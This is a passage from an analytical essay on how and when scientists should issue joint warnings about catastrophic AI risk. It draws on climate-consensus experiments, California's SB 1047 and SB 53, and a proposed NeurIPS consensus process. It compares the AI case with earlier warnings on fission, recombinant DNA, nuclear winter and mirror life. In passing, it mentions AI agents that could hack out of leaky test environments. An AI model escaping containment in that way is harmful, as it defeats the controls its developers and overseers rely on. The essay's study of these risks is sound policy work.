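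A later experiment suggests that the effect on support for policy is weaker still. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), Većkalov and colleagues tested the climate message on 10,527 people. The message improved people's estimates of the consensus by 0.47 standard deviations and their beliefs about climate change by 0.06 to 0.10, but it did not directly increase their support for public action. A second version, which added that scientists also agree that climate change is a crisis, worked no better.

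Some of these researchers argue that the small effects build on one another. Learning that scientists agree makes someone slightly more convinced of the danger, which then makes them slightly more willing to support a policy. This could matter over a long campaign, but one announcement of agreement is unlikely to produce public demand for a law within a few years.

Scientists can't truthfully announce a consensus about AI catastrophe, so experiments on disagreement are more relevant. In a survey experiment with Americans, Aklin and Urpelainen found that even modest dissent among scientists reduced support for environmental policy (*Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, 2014).

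The way journalists present a disagreement can also affect how much agreement the public sees. Koehler (2016), in *Can journalistic "false balance" distort public perception of consensus in expert opinion?*, told participants exactly how many experts on a panel took each side of various questions. Some participants also read a comment from one expert on each side. Despite having the counts, these participants were worse at distinguishing questions on which the experts largely agreed from those on which they were divided, and less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy.

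Most news reports about AI risk quote people on each side without saying how many experts hold each view. A story that sets Hinton against Huang gives each side one voice, even though Huang is not an AI researcher. Koehler's evidence suggests that a joint statement with hundreds of signatories could lose much of its effect when a broadcaster invites one signatory to debate one critic.

Scientists who disagree could reduce the damage to a joint warning by publishing the range of their estimates together, so that the public hears about an uncertain risk rather than a conflict between experts. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, found that messages about conflict between experts tended to reduce people's trust or belief in the science, whereas messages that gave a range or a probability usually did no harm. Some sceptics would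 have to take part, though, and they may see little reason to help a warning they think is misguided.

Comparable evidence on AI is much thinner. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that conflicting messages from experts such as LeCun, Bengio and Hinton spread through the media and shape public opinion, and that competing interpretations can grow into rival coalitions and policy demands. The argument is plausible but theoretical. In Field's experiment, short texts by individual experts did not significantly change participants' views, but Field did not tell participants how many experts agreed. A researcher could fill part of this gap cheaply by telling randomly assigned groups that 20%, 40% or 80% of AI scientists support a measure, then comparing the groups' answers.

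The climate results might understate the effect on people's views of AI. Americans have had decades to form views on global warming, often along party lines, and Većkalov and colleagues found that the messages worked better on people who were less familiar with them. Many people are still making up their minds about AI, so both agreement and public quarrels among experts could influence them more.

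### California's SB 1047

Leading researchers split over California's Senate Bill 1047 in 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued developers over failures that led to disasters such as mass casualties.

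Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell supported the bill. LeCun opposed it because he rejected the idea that AI poses an existential risk. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who led the creation of the ImageNet dataset, also opposed it, but she argued that it would hurt academic research and developers who share their models openly. OpenAI, Google and Meta objected too. Anthropic won some amendments and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

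Despite the disagreement, the legislature passed the bill at the end of August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. He also said that it took no account of whether a system was used in high-risk settings, and that it could hold back innovation.

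He agreed with the bill's author that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public, but he wanted rules based on better evidence about what AI systems could do and how they were developing. He did not say that the danger was imaginary or that experts disagreed too much for the state to act. His view was closer to the evidence dilemma than to LeCun's position.

Newsom's veto message may not give all his reasons. He was also under pressure from technology companies and prominent Democrats in Congress, and the well-known scientists who opposed the bill made it easier for him to veto it without seeming to reject science. The message doesn't show how much their opposition mattered, so the case is weak evidence that division among researchers caused the bill to fail.

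After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts that included Li to advise on a replacement. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. It has no compulsory audits or shutdown requirement. The new law still uses the 10²⁶ threshold, so the focus on large models can't have been the decisive problem with the vetoed bill. The biggest change was that the state required less of companies. California lost a year and several of the stronger measures, but it got mandatory reporting of serious incidents.

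### Claims that researchers can agree on sooner

Organisers who want to avoid a public split can wait until more of their colleagues agree with them. Suppose a warning has a 10% chance of getting its measures adopted in time if most researchers dispute it, and would have a 15% chance with broad support if time were no constraint. If building that support takes three years, waiting is better only when the chance of running out of time during those years is less than a third. These numbers are invented, but they show how much agreement must improve a warning's chances to justify a long delay.

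Scientists who speak now have to expect rebuttals like Huang's. A rebuttal does less damage when the warning doesn't depend on the disputed point. In the same interview in which he attacked Hinton's estimate, Huang said that AI companies that can't control their models should not release them, and he supported outside auditors (Dina, 2026, *'Don't ship the product'*). Hinton and Huang disagree about extinction, but both could sign a statement that a company should not release a model it can't control.

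Huang and Hinton would probably still argue about who decides whether a model is under control. Huang's position is compatible with companies choosing their own auditors, while Hinton wants a government regulator with the power to refuse. A disagreement like this can go unnoticed in a narrow statement until someone tries to turn the statement into law.

Some scientists are already trying the narrower approach. On the day the Guardian published Hinton's reply, he and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in a letter about containing AI models that can hack, Constantin reports. A researcher who considers extinction a fantasy could support the request, since the summer's break-ins showed everyone that containment had failed. LeCun himself criticized the companies involved for testing their agents in leaky environments.

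A narrower claim brings forward *E*, the date on which the evidence would persuade most sceptics. For containment, that date may already have passed. But a narrower claim also justifies less. Better containment during hacking tests would do little about a company that hands its research over to AI and loses track of what the systems are doing. If scientists push only for what everyone can accept, they may win a measure that doesn't address the danger they fear most.

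### A consensus process at NeurIPS

Scientists can agree on narrow claims more easily if somebody organises the effort. In October 2025, Bommasani proposed in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, should do this. The conference drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, and Bommasani argued that no other institution could bring together so many AI scientists or speak for them so credibly. He thought the International AI Safety Report should keep to summarising evidence, and that governments' AI summits were too political for scientists to reach agreement there.

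His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988. Its authors reach conclusions through repeated discussion instead of voting. When they can't agree, they use standard terms tied to stated probabilities, and they may describe other interpretations or attach dissenting comments. Governments edit the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science.

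Bommasani suggested cheap trials first: a working group that meets all year, a conference track for research on policy, and debates with surveys of researchers before and after. He picked two questions to start with, which tests of AI models are good enough for laws to rely on and how to set thresholds for which models a law covers. One of Newsom's objections to SB 1047 was about such thresholds.

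He expected critics to say that AI researchers disagree too much to reach consensus, and he gave three answers. First, consensus is worth attempting even if it is difficult, since climate scientists also disagreed fiercely and reached it through sustained effort. Second, people who disagree about fundamentals can still want the same things, such as better ways to measure what models do. Third, where researchers are uncertain, they can agree on how to reduce the uncertainty. He gave the example of openly released models. Experts dispute how dangerous these models are, but many now agree that the right question is how much risk a release adds to what already exists.

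Bommasani's second and third answers are convincing for the questions he chose. The first is weaker because climate scientists could check their models against a long temperature record, and nobody has a record of AI catastrophes. None of the answers gives reason to think Hinton and LeCun would agree on the chance of extinction, and Bommasani does not say that researchers can or should agree on everything.

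He also reports a criticism of the IPCC that is more serious for AI. Scientists agree more easily on expected outcomes than on extreme ones, so a body that seeks consensus may play down or omit the worst cases. AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. A NeurIPS consensus could therefore be accurate about everything it covered and still mislead a minister who took the omission of catastrophe to mean that scientists were not worried about it. The working group could prevent some of this by publishing the spread of opinion on extreme risks alongside its agreed findings.

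The IPCC is also slow, with six full assessments in 37 years. The proposed NeurIPS working group could move faster on a small question, because the conference meets every December and the group would operate all year. But NeurIPS's leaders and much of its funding are close to the AI industry, as Bommasani acknowledges. He thinks the conference can manage this as it already manages conflicts of interest in reviewing papers. That may be harder when the question is which tests the sponsors' own models must pass.

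If the climate experiments are a guide, announcing a NeurIPS consensus would change public opinion only slightly. A consensus could have more effect through the law. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to test them with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, but it doesn't specify the methods. If researchers agreed on them, regulators could use them without waiting for a new statute. The agreement would also provide the test that a conditional commitment needs, and LeCun and Hinton could both help design that test without settling their argument about extinction.

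## How scientists timed earlier warnings: fission, recombinant DNA, nuclear winter and mirror life

Scientists in other fields have also had to decide whether to speak before their colleagues agreed with them. Four cases are well documented: the attempt to keep research on nuclear fission secret in 1939, the pause in genetic engineering in 1974, the warnings of nuclear winter in 1983, and the warning about mirror life in 2024. For each case, this section covers how far off scientists thought the danger was, what evidence they had, who disagreed, what they asked for, and what followed.

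### Fission, 1939 to 1940

In 1933, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realised that if an atom struck by one particle gave off two, the process might multiply into an enormously powerful chain reaction. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935, he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. According to the historian Weart in *Scientists with a secret*, he feared that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". Leading British physicists disliked secrecy and thought his chain reaction would not work. They were right that the mechanisms he was considering at the time would fail.

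In January 1939, news reached New York that neutrons could split uranium atoms. If the splitting released more neutrons, a chain reaction might be possible after all. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work secret, and Fermi answered, "Nuts!" In his reminiscences, published in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled that both of them wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming one would happen and taking precautions.

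By mid-March, experiments at Columbia and in Paris had shown that fission releases neutrons. Szilard later wrote that he then had little doubt "the world was headed for grief", according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history. The Columbia group estimated about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. German troops occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia the day before the group sent its papers to a journal. Fermi still believed in publishing, but he agreed to go along with the majority and asked the journal to delay publication.

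Szilard and his friends proposed that journals delay printing physicists' papers. Physicists could continue their experiments and would still submit their papers as usual, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Within about two weeks, the organisers had won over prominent physicists in Britain, a laboratory in Washington and the editor of the main American physics journal. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion and that anyone could keep the important results secret, but he agreed to cooperate.

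Frédéric Joliot, who led the Paris group, refused. His group cabled that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history, attributes the refusal to a letter that had already appeared in print. Weart found several more reasons. Joliot believed in open science, thought a bomb was many years away if it was possible at all, and needed to publish first to attract money for developing nuclear power. As far as he knew, the plan came from two refugees on the edge of Columbia's scientific community. A news agency had also wrongly reported that the Washington laboratory had announced the main discovery.

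The organisers had caused part of this problem. In February, Szilard had written to Joliot that a cable might follow, and when none came for weeks, the French assumed he had dropped the idea. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days after Szilard did and never mentioned secrecy. Weart thinks a request from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American might have seemed more plausible. Joliot's group also believed that laboratories everywhere were racing to do the same experiment, but Columbia was the only other one doing it.

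After Joliot's refusal, the Columbia physicists published too. In April, the French team estimated that each fission released three or four neutrons, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, and official research programmes followed.

Szilard had failed to persuade other physicists to keep their fission results secret, but they began to do so because of the war. In the spring of 1940, Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so it was suitable for building a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the result, but a senior colleague persuaded him to keep it secret. German scientists later measured carbon wrongly and chose a much rarer material, and they never had enough of it. In June, as German troops pursued the French army, the physicist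 Gregory Breit asked American journals to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. Within weeks, American physicists were withholding all their sensitive results without any order from the government.

*D* had passed for the news that fission releases neutrons, but not for the finding about carbon or for the route to plutonium, which another physicist had just worked out. A late push for secrecy was still useful because those two findings could be kept secret. It protected against a German bomb, though not against nuclear weapons in general. Szilard had meanwhile helped start the American research that led to the bombs of 1945.

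People have cited Szilard as someone who foresaw a dangerous technology and reduced the risk. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a study by Katja Grace of whether this is true. In Weart's account, Szilard's foresight is clearer than his success. He failed to persuade his colleagues in 1935 and again in 1939, and succeeded only once the war had changed their minds.

### Recombinant DNA, 1973 to 1976

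By 1973, biologists could join DNA from different organisms, producing what they called recombinant DNA. They often copied it inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut, and some worried that harmful new combinations could spread to people. Scientists at a conference that year asked the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the problem. In July 1974, eleven members of a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published their answer as an open letter.

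Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. For a wider class of experiments with animal DNA, they asked only that researchers weigh the plans carefully. They wanted the National Institutes of Health to oversee research on the hazards and draw up guidelines, and they proposed an international meeting early in 1975.

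Several groups were already planning experiments with DNA from new sources, so the possible danger was close. The evidence was thin, and Berg and colleagues admitted that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research would suffer. But the deferral was to last only until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading.

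Many scientists protested the moratorium, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that everyone observed it. Time's *Doomsday* found no comparable attempt at self-policing since the physicists' effort of 1939. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met with lawyers and others at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated risk, such as using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory.

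NIH issued guidelines in June 1976, twenty-three months after the letter. The deferral itself began almost immediately, because the request went to the people who would have done the experiments. But biologists could not control how others responded. In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, imposed its own temporary halt on the riskier work.

The feared diseases did not appear. NIH began to relax its rules within three years, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments. James Watson, who had signed the letter, came to regret it and said scientists had greatly exaggerated the danger. Defenders of the pause reply that nobody could have known this in 1974, and that officials were able to loosen the rules as evidence came in.

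The defenders have the better argument about the decision to pause. Watson judged it partly by an outcome he could not have foreseen, and the most restrictive part lasted only about seven months. Their reply is less convincing as a defence of every rule that followed, because researchers had to meet strict requirements for several years while regulators caught up with the evidence. The case shows that a warning can be mistaken about the danger and still do little harm, if the scientists who issue it ask for narrow measures that are easy to reverse.

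### Nuclear winter, 1983 to 1990

On 30 October 1983, more than ten million Americans received a magazine in which Carl Sagan, an astronomer and television presenter, warned of a new danger from nuclear war. Smoke from burning cities could block out sunlight around the world, causing crops to fail and far more people to starve. *Science* had accepted a paper on the subject by Sagan and four colleagues but did not publish it until 23 December, nearly eight weeks after the magazine article, according to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*.

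Nobody could say when a nuclear winter might happen, since a war could have started at any time. The evidence came from a computer model. In its main scenario, a 5,000-megaton nuclear war lowered land temperatures to about −20°C within a month. Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024), in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, report the main criticisms of the model. It was one-dimensional, so it could represent changes with height but not differences between places. It also ignored climate feedbacks and poorly represented how smoke would clear from the atmosphere.

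Sagan's request in *Nuclear Winter* (1983) was far more ambitious than the physicists' or the biologists'. He pointed out that the world had fewer than 3,000 cities with at least 100,000 people, and concluded that deterrence required vastly fewer weapons than existed. He wanted the superpowers to cut their arsenals below the level that could cause a nuclear winter, which he put at 500 to 2,000 warheads. They had about 40,000, so even the higher figure meant a cut of 95%.

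Critics attacked both the science and the motives behind it. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) called the warning a publicity campaign for disarmament and described Sagan as its leading "prophet of doom". The physicist Edward Teller, who favoured more weapons research and a space-based missile defence, testified to Congress in opposition to Sagan. Because Sagan already opposed the arms race, critics could easily say that his politics had shaped his conclusions. In 1984, supporters of missile defence founded the George C. Marshall Institute, which pressed news organisations to balance criticism of the programme with favourable opinions.

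Some of the criticism came from scientists with better models. In 1986, the atmospheric scientist Starley Thompson said nothing in his group's simulations suggested human extinction was a real possibility. Some researchers began to speak of a severe but survivable "nuclear fall". In a Retro Report documentary, the physicist Michael MacCracken says the disagreement was about how bad the effects would be, and that the warning "didn't have to be quite hyped so much". Frank von Hippel, another physicist, thinks many people concluded they no longer needed to worry.

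They had less reason to relax than they thought. Scouras and colleagues count eleven comprehensive studies in the eight years after the first paper, and most found serious global effects, though often milder than the original prediction. Improved models in the early 1990s still gave average temperature drops of 10 to 20°C on land. Research had almost stopped by 1994, though no one had disproved the main claim. Scientists still disagree about the size of the effect, which they cannot test safely.

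Sagan's campaign drew attention to nuclear winter and prompted research. Congress held several hearings and ordered the Department of Defense to report on it, and government agencies paid for many of the studies. But officials interpreted the findings to fit what they already believed. The department concluded that nuclear winter strengthened the case for existing American policy, and President Reagan used it to justify missile defence. Soviet officials used it to argue against the American idea of a limited nuclear war.

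It is harder to say whether the warning helped to reduce arsenals. Smithsonian magazine reports that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev named Sagan in 1988 as a major influence on ending proliferation, and von Hippel says the prospect of nuclear winter increased Gorbachev's concern about the arms race. But Scouras and colleagues found no definitive evidence of a significant effect on policy. Leaders often sign treaties for several reasons, and they may have their own motives for praising a famous scientist.

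Scouras and colleagues attribute the loss of interest mainly to the end of the Cold War, along with impractical proposals, scientific uncertainty and the mixing of science with politics, so it is not good evidence that Sagan spoke too early, either. If he had waited eight weeks for the paper to come out, he would have avoided an easy complaint, but the model would have been just as crude. Waiting three years for better models would have kept the public uninformed during a dangerous period. He might have done better to publish when he did but emphasize extinction less and keep the finding separate from his case for disarmament.

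### Mirror life, from December 2024

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth mostly uses only one form of each. Chemists already make some mirror-image molecules for medicine, and biologists have considered building a whole bacterium from them. In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that such a bacterium might be dangerous.

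Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not recognise it, and most existing antibiotics would probably fail. The 38 authors published a 299-page technical report with their article, but they extrapolated much of their case from known biology. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that nobody can confirm the worst predictions without making the organism. AI researchers likewise can't confirm the worst predictions about a system capable of taking over without building one.

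Two of the authors wrote in Think Global Health that someone could build mirror bacteria within 10 to 30 years, and that some of the group had spent years working towards the technology. They were giving up a goal of their own, so critics could not easily accuse them of using the danger to promote an older cause, as Sagan's critics had accused him. According to a release from JCVI, a research institute, *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from "mirror bacteria"* (2024), they asked for a broad discussion. They also said nobody should create mirror bacteria without convincing evidence that the bacteria would be safe.

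John Glass, who signed the warning, told *Nature* in 2025 that "pretty much everyone" agreed that creating mirror life was a very bad idea. Ireland (2026) adds in *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* that preventing it is proving harder than people might expect. British government science advisers have raised one doubt about the danger, according to the news site KZ24. The reversed molecules that might help a mirror bacterium evade the immune system might also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells.

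Scientists disagree more about which experiments to forbid than about whether to oppose making a mirror bacterium. The methods that could lead to one also produce useful drugs and diagnostic tools, so an early limit would block valuable research, while a late one might leave only a few steps to the organism. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, reports that some scientists want a ban and others want at least heavy restrictions.

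Institutions responded fairly quickly. *Mirror Life*, a March 2026 brief from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called the risks of self-replicating mirror organisms "extraordinarily high" and recommended a global forum to define limits. UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a worldwide moratorium. In July, 19 months after the warning, the United States banned federal funding for creating mirror organisms. If the capability was at least ten years away in 2024, the ban came more than eight years before it.

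The organisers of a September 2026 meeting in Singapore write in The Straits Times that there is still no binding global ban, and that rules about public funding leave out much privately funded work. The available time may also be shrinking. In 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. The cell showed progress in assembling lifelike systems from non-living parts, though it was not a mirror cell. Dario Amodei has argued that sufficiently powerful AI could shorten the time needed to build a mirror bacterium.

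### Which cases favour moving early

| Case | How far off the danger seemed | Evidence when scientists spoke | Main disagreement | Request | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | Many years, if a bomb was possible | Fission releases neutrons | Whether a bomb was likely and secrecy could work | Delay publication | Failure in 1939, secrecy in 1940 |
| Recombinant DNA | Close: experiments already planned | Plausible reasoning, few data | Whether the risk justified a pause | Defer two types of experiment | Full compliance, then rules that NIH relaxed |
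| Nuclear winter | At any time, if war began | A simple climate model | How severe the cooling would be | Very large cuts in arsenals | Hearings and research, no proven effect on policy |
| Mirror life | 10 to 30 years | Extrapolation from known biology | How easily it would infect, and where to draw the line | Discussion, and no creation without evidence of safety | Calls for limits and a US funding ban |

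The mirror life case most directly supports early action. Scientists warned about it while the danger was still hypothetical and nobody had a product to defend, and they have already obtained one restriction. The warning succeeded in getting people to act, but nobody knows whether it will prevent harm. If no mirror bacterium appears, people may decide that the danger was imaginary, as many did about the year-2000 software problem.

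In the spring of 1939, a delay of a few weeks mattered because each publication on fission made the next one harder to stop. But an early failure need not ruin a later attempt. British physicists rebuffed Szilard in 1935, but prominent ones supported his plan four years later, when the evidence was better. The loss of credibility, *k* in the decision model, was apparently small in Britain.

Governments and advisory bodies took biologists seriously about mirror life half a century after the alarm over recombinant DNA proved unnecessary, which suggests that people can forgive a profession for such an alarm. But the two warnings came from largely different scientists, and fifty years is long enough for most people to forget a grievance. AI researchers who need to issue a second warning within two or three years can't assume that audiences will be as forgiving.

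Nuclear winter is the best evidence for caution. Sagan's most frightening claims reached the public first, and later corrections made many people think that the whole danger had gone away. Based on the research on false alarms, we would expect this when a confident warning comes with a demanding request. But the case is more useful for deciding how scientists should phrase a warning, and what they should attach to it, than for deciding when they should issue one.

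### Why these cases cannot settle the question

These warnings became famous, and scientists whose early warnings nobody noticed have left fewer records. A fair test would need a list of comparable warnings chosen without regard to how they turned out. AI Impacts has begun to collect cases of early action against novel risks. Its page assesses how well each case fits that description but leaves for later whether the action succeeded.

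Even an unbiased sample of four would be too small. If early warnings did good only half the time, someone who picked four at random would still find three or more successes about 31% of the time. The four cases here also differ in the kind of danger, the size of the request and the political setting, so nobody can isolate the effect of timing.

### What AI lacks

The successful pauses relied on small communities. Only two groups were doing the crucial fission experiment in early 1939, and in 1940 Breit could reach the important American physicists and journal editors by letter. In 1974, biologists could name the experiments that worried them and knew most of the laboratories able to do them. AI research involves many thousands of people, and a company can train a dangerous model without submitting anything to a journal. The few companies that build the largest models are easier to find,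 but they may still be unwilling to stop.

Commercial pressure was also weak in 1974. Herbert Boyer signed Berg's letter and co-founded Genentech, one of the first genetic engineering companies, two years later. A similar request in 1980 would have met resistance from investors as well as curious scientists. So far, almost every benefit expected from mirror organisms could come more safely from mirror molecules. With AI, the abilities that worry scientists are often the ones customers pay for, and companies have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to improving them. Joliot's hope of funding for nuclear power shows that even a modest economic interest can make a laboratory refuse to take part.

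Nuclear winter resembles AI more closely because rival governments believed their security depended on the dangerous technology, scientists could not test the worst outcome, and critics had strong interests of their own. The scientists who warned of it won hearings and research money but had no proven effect on the weapons. AI researchers have one advantage, because they can run experiments on existing systems and learn from incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

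In 1974, biologists could pause recombinant DNA experiments as soon as they agreed to, because they controlled the experiments. Many of the scientists who warn about AI work outside the companies that train the largest models. To pause that training, they would need the companies' consent or a law, and getting either would take more time after they agreed.

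## What joint statements on AI asked for and what followed, 2015 to 2026

AI researchers cannot pause development of the largest models themselves, so they have mostly asked others to act: research funders in 2015, AI companies in 2023 and the US government in 2026. The requests in the six main statements range from more research to a ban on superintelligence. Comparing the six shows fairly well whose support scientists gain or lose by asking for more. The statements' effects are much harder to judge, because new models, alarming incidents and elections came in the same months.

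### Research and principles, 2015 to 2017

In early January 2015, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico. It then published an open letter calling for more research on how to make AI "robust and beneficial". More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk.

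The Future of Life Institute's 2015 letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, is mostly about AI's benefits. The signatories wanted research to ensure that AI systems do what people want, and the letter mentions "pitfalls" but not extinction. It lists 11,251 signatures, including those of Hinton, Bengio, LeCun, Yudkowsky and Jensen Huang. People who now contradict one another in public could all agree that the subject needed research, and they gave up almost nothing by agreeing. Toby Ord, who also signed, had recommended recruiting people to the subject six months earlier, and a letter with thousands of names is one way to do that.

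On 15 January, just after the letter came out, Elon Musk announced $10 million in grants for the research it proposed, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. Musk had signed the letter and attended the conference, so he may have decided to give the money beforehand. Even so, none of the later statements got what it asked for so quickly.

In 2017, the Future of Life Institute took researchers to Asilomar, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA. The AI researchers worked in small groups to find "basic principles we could all agree on" (Future of Life Institute, 2017), and ended up with 23. One was that systems designed to improve themselves recursively should be subject to strict safety and control measures. A participant who supported the principles called them ambitious but "top level", and thought clarifying them would take work.

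The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which has 5,720 signatures, describes the principles as among the most influential sets of AI governance principles, though this is the organisers' own assessment. The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 left with specific precautions to take in their laboratories. The AI researchers of 2017 named the danger that now worries them most, but the principles included no test, verifier or penalty, so nobody had to act on it.

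### The pause letter, March 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI published a much more demanding letter, which called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024), FLI's own review a year later, reports more than 30,000 signatories. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) gives over 50,000 after less than two months. Neither source explains the difference.

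In a paper for an MIT course, Struckman and Kupiec asked why experts had signed the letter calling for a six-month pause. They emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost nobody had signed with much hope that the pause would happen, and several did not think it was the right step. A large majority did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong.

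People signed the letter because they thought AI was moving too fast and wanted to draw attention to it. Peter Reiner, a psychiatry professor, hoped the letter would give companies an excuse to be cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators, because he thought they could change things but a thousand signatures would not. Many signatories worried more about misinformation, fraud and lost jobs than about extinction.

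The sample is small, and people who answer such emails may differ from those who don't. But if these 37 are at all typical, a demanding request repels fewer experts than one might expect, because some treat it as a way to get attention. The public, however, sees a list of experts who apparently fear the worst and want a halt. If neither a halt nor a disaster follows, critics can blame the signatories for a prediction that most of them never made.

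No company paused, and Aguirre thinks that, if anything, the companies sped up. Governments did more. Within a year of the letter, President Biden signed an executive order telling developers to share safety test results with the government, 28 countries signed a declaration on AI safety at the Bletchley Park summit, and the European Parliament passed the AI Act. The letter cannot have started the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed two years earlier. The letter may have helped bring about the order and the summit, but so may the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which politicians could try for themselves.

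Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that the pause proposed in the 2023 letter "made little sense back then" because researchers could not have used the time well. In his view, the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or hacking, so studying them to learn how to control later systems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

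This is a reasonable objection to a pause for technical research, although Amodei ran one of the companies it would have stopped. It is a weaker objection to pushing for a law. If September 2028 is the deadline, the push for a law that takes as long as the AI Act had to start by mid-2023. The letter may therefore have been too early as a request for a pause but just in time as a call for legislation.

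### The extinction statement, May 2023

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers, executives and others signed it, including Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, as Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

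Altman and Hassabis had not signed the pause letter. The extinction statement described the danger more bluntly but called only for attention, so the head of an AI company could sign it and still approve a larger training run. Goudarzi asked why people with such grave fears kept releasing and improving the technology. The linguist Emily Bender thought the warning was meant to distract from what the companies were already doing, such as taking data without permission and using huge amounts of energy.

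The statement came only ten weeks after the pause letter, so it is almost impossible to tell which of them, if either, influenced the Bletchley summit that November. The statement made the fear of extinction harder to dismiss as a fringe view because of who had signed it.

A year later, company employees made a narrower request, for whistleblower protections. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports current and former staff's complaint that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. In September 2025, California's SB 53 gave whistleblowers some protection. This matches the request but does not by itself prove that legislators were responding to the letter.

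### The superintelligence statement, October 2025

In October 2025, FLI went further than a pause and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Soon after the launch, the Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter that the statement had over 50,000 signatures, and described the signatories as the broadest group ever to back an open letter on AI safety. They included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and politicians from the left and the right. FLI's count has since reached 134,015.

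The first condition would be very hard to meet. LeCun already thinks people can design AI to be safe, while Irving argues that the decisive test could come too late. If they continue to disagree, there will be no consensus and the ban will never end. People who want a permanent ban may not mind. Others may have signed without expecting a ban, just as many signatories of the pause letter didn't expect a pause.

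In September 2026, eleven months after the statement, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Common Dreams reports that the bill would prohibit the development and deployment of superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology. This is close to what the signatories wanted and in some ways goes further, but Congress has not passed the bill.

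### Pacing the Frontier, July 2026

The next major statement was *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, which only employees of leading AI developers could sign. The signatories wrote that AI research might soon be largely automated, that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development.

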